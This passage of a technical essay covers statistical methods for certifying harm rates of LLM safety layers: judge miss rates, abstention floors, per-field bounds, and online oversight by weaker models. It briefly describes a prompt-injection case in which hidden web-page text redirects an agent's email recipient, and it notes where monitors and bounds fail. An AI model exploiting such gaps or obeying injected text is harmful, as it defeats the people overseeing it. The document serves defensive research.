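3. Keep the settings whose p-values are small enough after a correction for testing several at once.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining setting has a true harm rate of at most α. The developer can choose any of them, such as the one that refuses the fewest harmless prompts, and can use the same data to choose. The argument makes no assumption about how harm varies with λ.

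To correct for testing several settings, the developer can divide δ by the number of settings (a Bonferroni correction) or, as Kotte did, test the settings in a fixed order, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. The table shows what each rule allows for a 1% target and 1,000 prompts.

| Rule | Guarantee | Most harmful responses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | On average, if the loss is monotone | 9 |
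| Learn then Test, fixed order | 95% confidence | 4 for each setting, until one fails |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni with seven settings | 95% confidence | 2 for each setting |

Any fixed order is valid, but if the developer starts with the strongest correction and it fails, the procedure certifies nothing, even if a moderate strength would have passed. When it isn't clear where the risk is lowest, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the list and dividing δ among them.

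Learn then Test needs independent cases, whereas conformal risk control needs only exchangeable ones, but Learn then Test can handle several settings and several kinds of risk together. For example, a developer could search over the threshold and the steering strength jointly while capping both harmful responses and refusals of harmless prompts. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control with a single threshold to control hallucinations, and Learn then Test with a two-dimensional grid of settings to control omissions.

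### What invariance can still add

None of these tests uses a theorem about hidden states. Two systems that produce the same number of harmful responses get the same bound, even if only one of them has a proof that its states stay in C.

Barrier methods can still lower the harm rate itself, as BarrierSteer did on static attacks, and a system with a lower harm rate can pass the test at a stricter target. But the reduction comes from the correction, which a developer could use without proving anything about it.

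The proof matters more when conditions change in ways a test sample can't cover. A statistical bound describes an average over the sampled prompts and no longer holds if an adversary chooses the inputs. An invariance theorem applies to every trajectory that meets its assumptions, and some versions allow any disturbance up to a stated size. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, for example, a safety margin kept more of the disturbed trials inside the boundary. For a deployed model, disturbances might come from rounding differences or from compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware. A proof that these can't push the states out of C would be useful.

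That protection covers only membership of C. If the disturbance also makes accepted states more likely to lead to harmful text, the harm rate rises even though the theorem still holds. So I think it is fair to describe invariance as an engineering property that may make a tested system more robust, and the robustness of the text also has to be tested.

### When the judge misses harm

All of these counts rely on the judge. Suppose it detects a share s of the harmful texts that the system produces. If the true harm rate is H, the judge labels at least sH of all responses harmful, since any false alarms only add to the count. An upper bound U on the judged harm rate therefore gives

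H ≤ U/s.

With U = 1%, the true harm rate is at most 1.25% if the judge detects 80% of harmful texts (s = 0.8), and at most 2% if it detects half (s = 0.5). A larger test can tighten U but does not change s.

A developer can estimate s by giving the judge texts that people have already labelled harmful. If the judge flags all 59 texts in an independent sample, s is at least 95% with 95% confidence. However, the s in the formula is for harmful texts that the steered system produces, which may be harder to recognise, especially if the probe learned from the same judge, as in BarrierSteer.

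Choosing settings by the judge's labels can make this worse. Suppose 1.2% of responses are harmful at setting A and the judge detects 90% of them, while at setting B, 2% are harmful and it detects 40%. The judged harm rates are 1.08% and 0.8%. With a 1% target and a large test, the developer would reject A and accept B, although B produces more harmful responses.

People can check the final system by reviewing a random sample of the responses that the judge passed. If they find no harm in 2,995 of them, undetected harm adds at most 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But the same number of human labels, if none showed harm, could certify a harm rate of at most 0.1% without the judge. The judge saves human effort only if the developer accepts a looser bound or has separate evidence about s.

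### How much a system must withhold

Some targets are out of reach unless the system withholds a lot of its output. Kotte proves this for systems that either release an output or withhold it. Let μ be the error rate if the system released everything, and require that at most a share α of the released outputs be wrong. If the system releases a share p, then even if every withheld output is wrong, μ is at most αp + (1 − p). Rearranging shows that the system must withhold at least

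(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its outputs. Better detectors, tighter statistics and more data can't lower this floor. Kotte also gives a higher floor for losses that never reach 1, but a harmful response counts as a full loss here.

The experiments measured task errors, not harmful text, in six open models on eight datasets. On one set of open-ended questions, the models' average error rate was 80%, so meeting a 10% target required withholding at least 78% of answers. At strict targets, the most successful of three statistical methods certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. In the main run, none of those 80 had an error rate above its target on the test data.

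For harmful text the floor is usually low, because most requests are harmless. If 2% of unfiltered responses are harmful, capping the harmful share of released responses at 0.1% requires withholding at least 1.9% of all responses. If 90% were harmful, as might happen under a concentrated attack, a 1% cap would require withholding about 90%. A real probe has to withhold more than the floor because it doesn't rank responses perfectly.

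Steering can avoid the original floor because it changes the outputs, and therefore μ. In the running example, steering lowers the harm rate from 2% to 0.39%. Meeting a 0.1% cap would then require withholding at least 0.29% of responses, compared with 1.9% without steering.

### Separate bounds for stages and parts

A developer can't tell from a single harm rate which part of the system is failing. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the total rate into contributions from each stage. Each stage is a language model, and a question passes from a small model to larger ones until one is confident enough to answer. A stage's contribution is the share of all questions that it accepts and answers wrongly. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20% but its contribution is 2%. Only one stage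 can accept each question, so the contributions add up to the total.

The residual harm rate divides in the same way, into harmful responses that the probe accepted and harmful responses that the controller steered. A developer with a 1% target could allow 0.5% for each.

Sun and colleagues fix the thresholds and budgets first, then check each stage on separate data. A stage with m accepted errors in n cases passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its budget, and the system goes into use only if every stage passes. With 1,000 prompts for each part, the steered system above could have at most four harmful responses in each and still pass. The method doesn't require monotonicity, because the developer checks one fixed configuration rather than searching for one that passes.

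The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it covers the whole procedure, including the cases where the configuration fails the check and the system is not used. A configuration with a true harm rate of 2% has about a 0.5% chance of producing nine or fewer harmful responses in 1,000 and therefore passing a single check at 1%. Averaged over all possible tests, the procedure causes very little harm, but a developer whose configuration passes by luck still deploys a system with a harm rate of 2%.

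The experiments concern wrong answers on three benchmarks, and the main budget is 45%, far too loose for a safety claim. The smallest budgets that passed were between 30% and 40%. The loss also doesn't count wrong fallback answers, which the system gives when no stage is confident. For harmful text, the fallback would have to be a refusal or something equally safe.

Like an overall miss rate, an overall bound can hide failures in a small but important category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that fill in the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and body of an email. An attacker may hide text in a web page to try to change the recipient. If one kind of field makes up a share p of all fields, a bound of α on the overall violation rate allows a rate of up to α/p for that kind. Fields that set a target, such as a recipient or an account, made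 up about 12% of the total, so an overall bound of 1% allows violations in about 8% of them. In one test with an overall bound of 10%, the actual overall rate was only 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked target field.

Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold and budget for each kind of field. With a 2% budget and a score that a deployed system could compute, violations in target fields stayed at or below 0.3% for all six models tested. But in replays of recorded runs, agents completed only 9.9% of tasks when the system rejected flagged calls, compared with 35.1% without a defence. Restoring flagged fields to trusted values instead raised completion to 25.2%.

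Rare categories remain a problem. Each data split had at most 22 calibration fields for credentials such as passwords, too few for a 1% budget, so Rahman and colleagues pooled them with other high-risk fields. The resulting guarantee applies to the pool as a whole, not to credentials separately.

### Control during deployment

The methods so far assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop this assumption and adjust the system as it runs. An agent proposes several actions, always including a safe baseline such as doing nothing. Weaker models act as overseers and score each action. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's, and the system picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own rating. After each step, the system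 updates its caution level:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the observed loss (1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one) and η is the step size. A harmful action raises λ, and a harmless one lowers it slightly.

Once λ reaches some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any advantage and the system always chooses the baseline. The baseline causes no harm, so λ can't rise above λ̄ + η. Since every harmful action pushes λ up, this limits how many there can be. After T steps, the average loss is at most

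α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T,

where λ₀ is the starting value. With λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.3 and a 1% target, the bound is 2.1% after 1,000 steps and about 1.1% after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of situations.

In exchange, the system needs a baseline that is always harmless and must learn the loss after every step. Refusal is a plausible baseline for a chatbot, but maximum steering strength is not because it can still produce harmful text. Late feedback adds at most D/T to the bound if the delay never exceeds D steps. Random errors in the feedback matter less over time if they average to zero. But a judge that misses harm errs in one direction, so the update holds the judged harm rate near α while the true rate can be as high as α/s in the long run.

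The method also tends to let violations rise to the permitted rate. Each harmless step lowers λ slightly, making the system less cautious, until something harmful happens and λ rises again. In tests with a coding agent and with text-based games, the violation rates were close to their targets. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

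A stricter goal is to keep the harm rate among released outputs below α at all times, whatever inputs arrive. Kotte proves that a method that gets feedback only on the outputs it releases can't guarantee this unless it releases nothing. After the inputs change, releasing some outputs is the only way to find out whether they have become harmful. Overman and Bayati's result is consistent with this because they average over all steps, including those where the system falls back on the baseline, and allow an excess at the start.

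Labels for withheld outputs remove the obstacle. Kotte tested a monitor with such labels on the 16 transfers between datasets. A fixed threshold had missed the target on 14 of them, but the monitor never exceeded it. Where the target was achievable, the monitor released 65% to 97% of outputs. A text-safety system could collect the same labels by having the judge read responses that users never see. The judge would then have to label every response, and its misses would still loosen the bound by a factor of 1/s.
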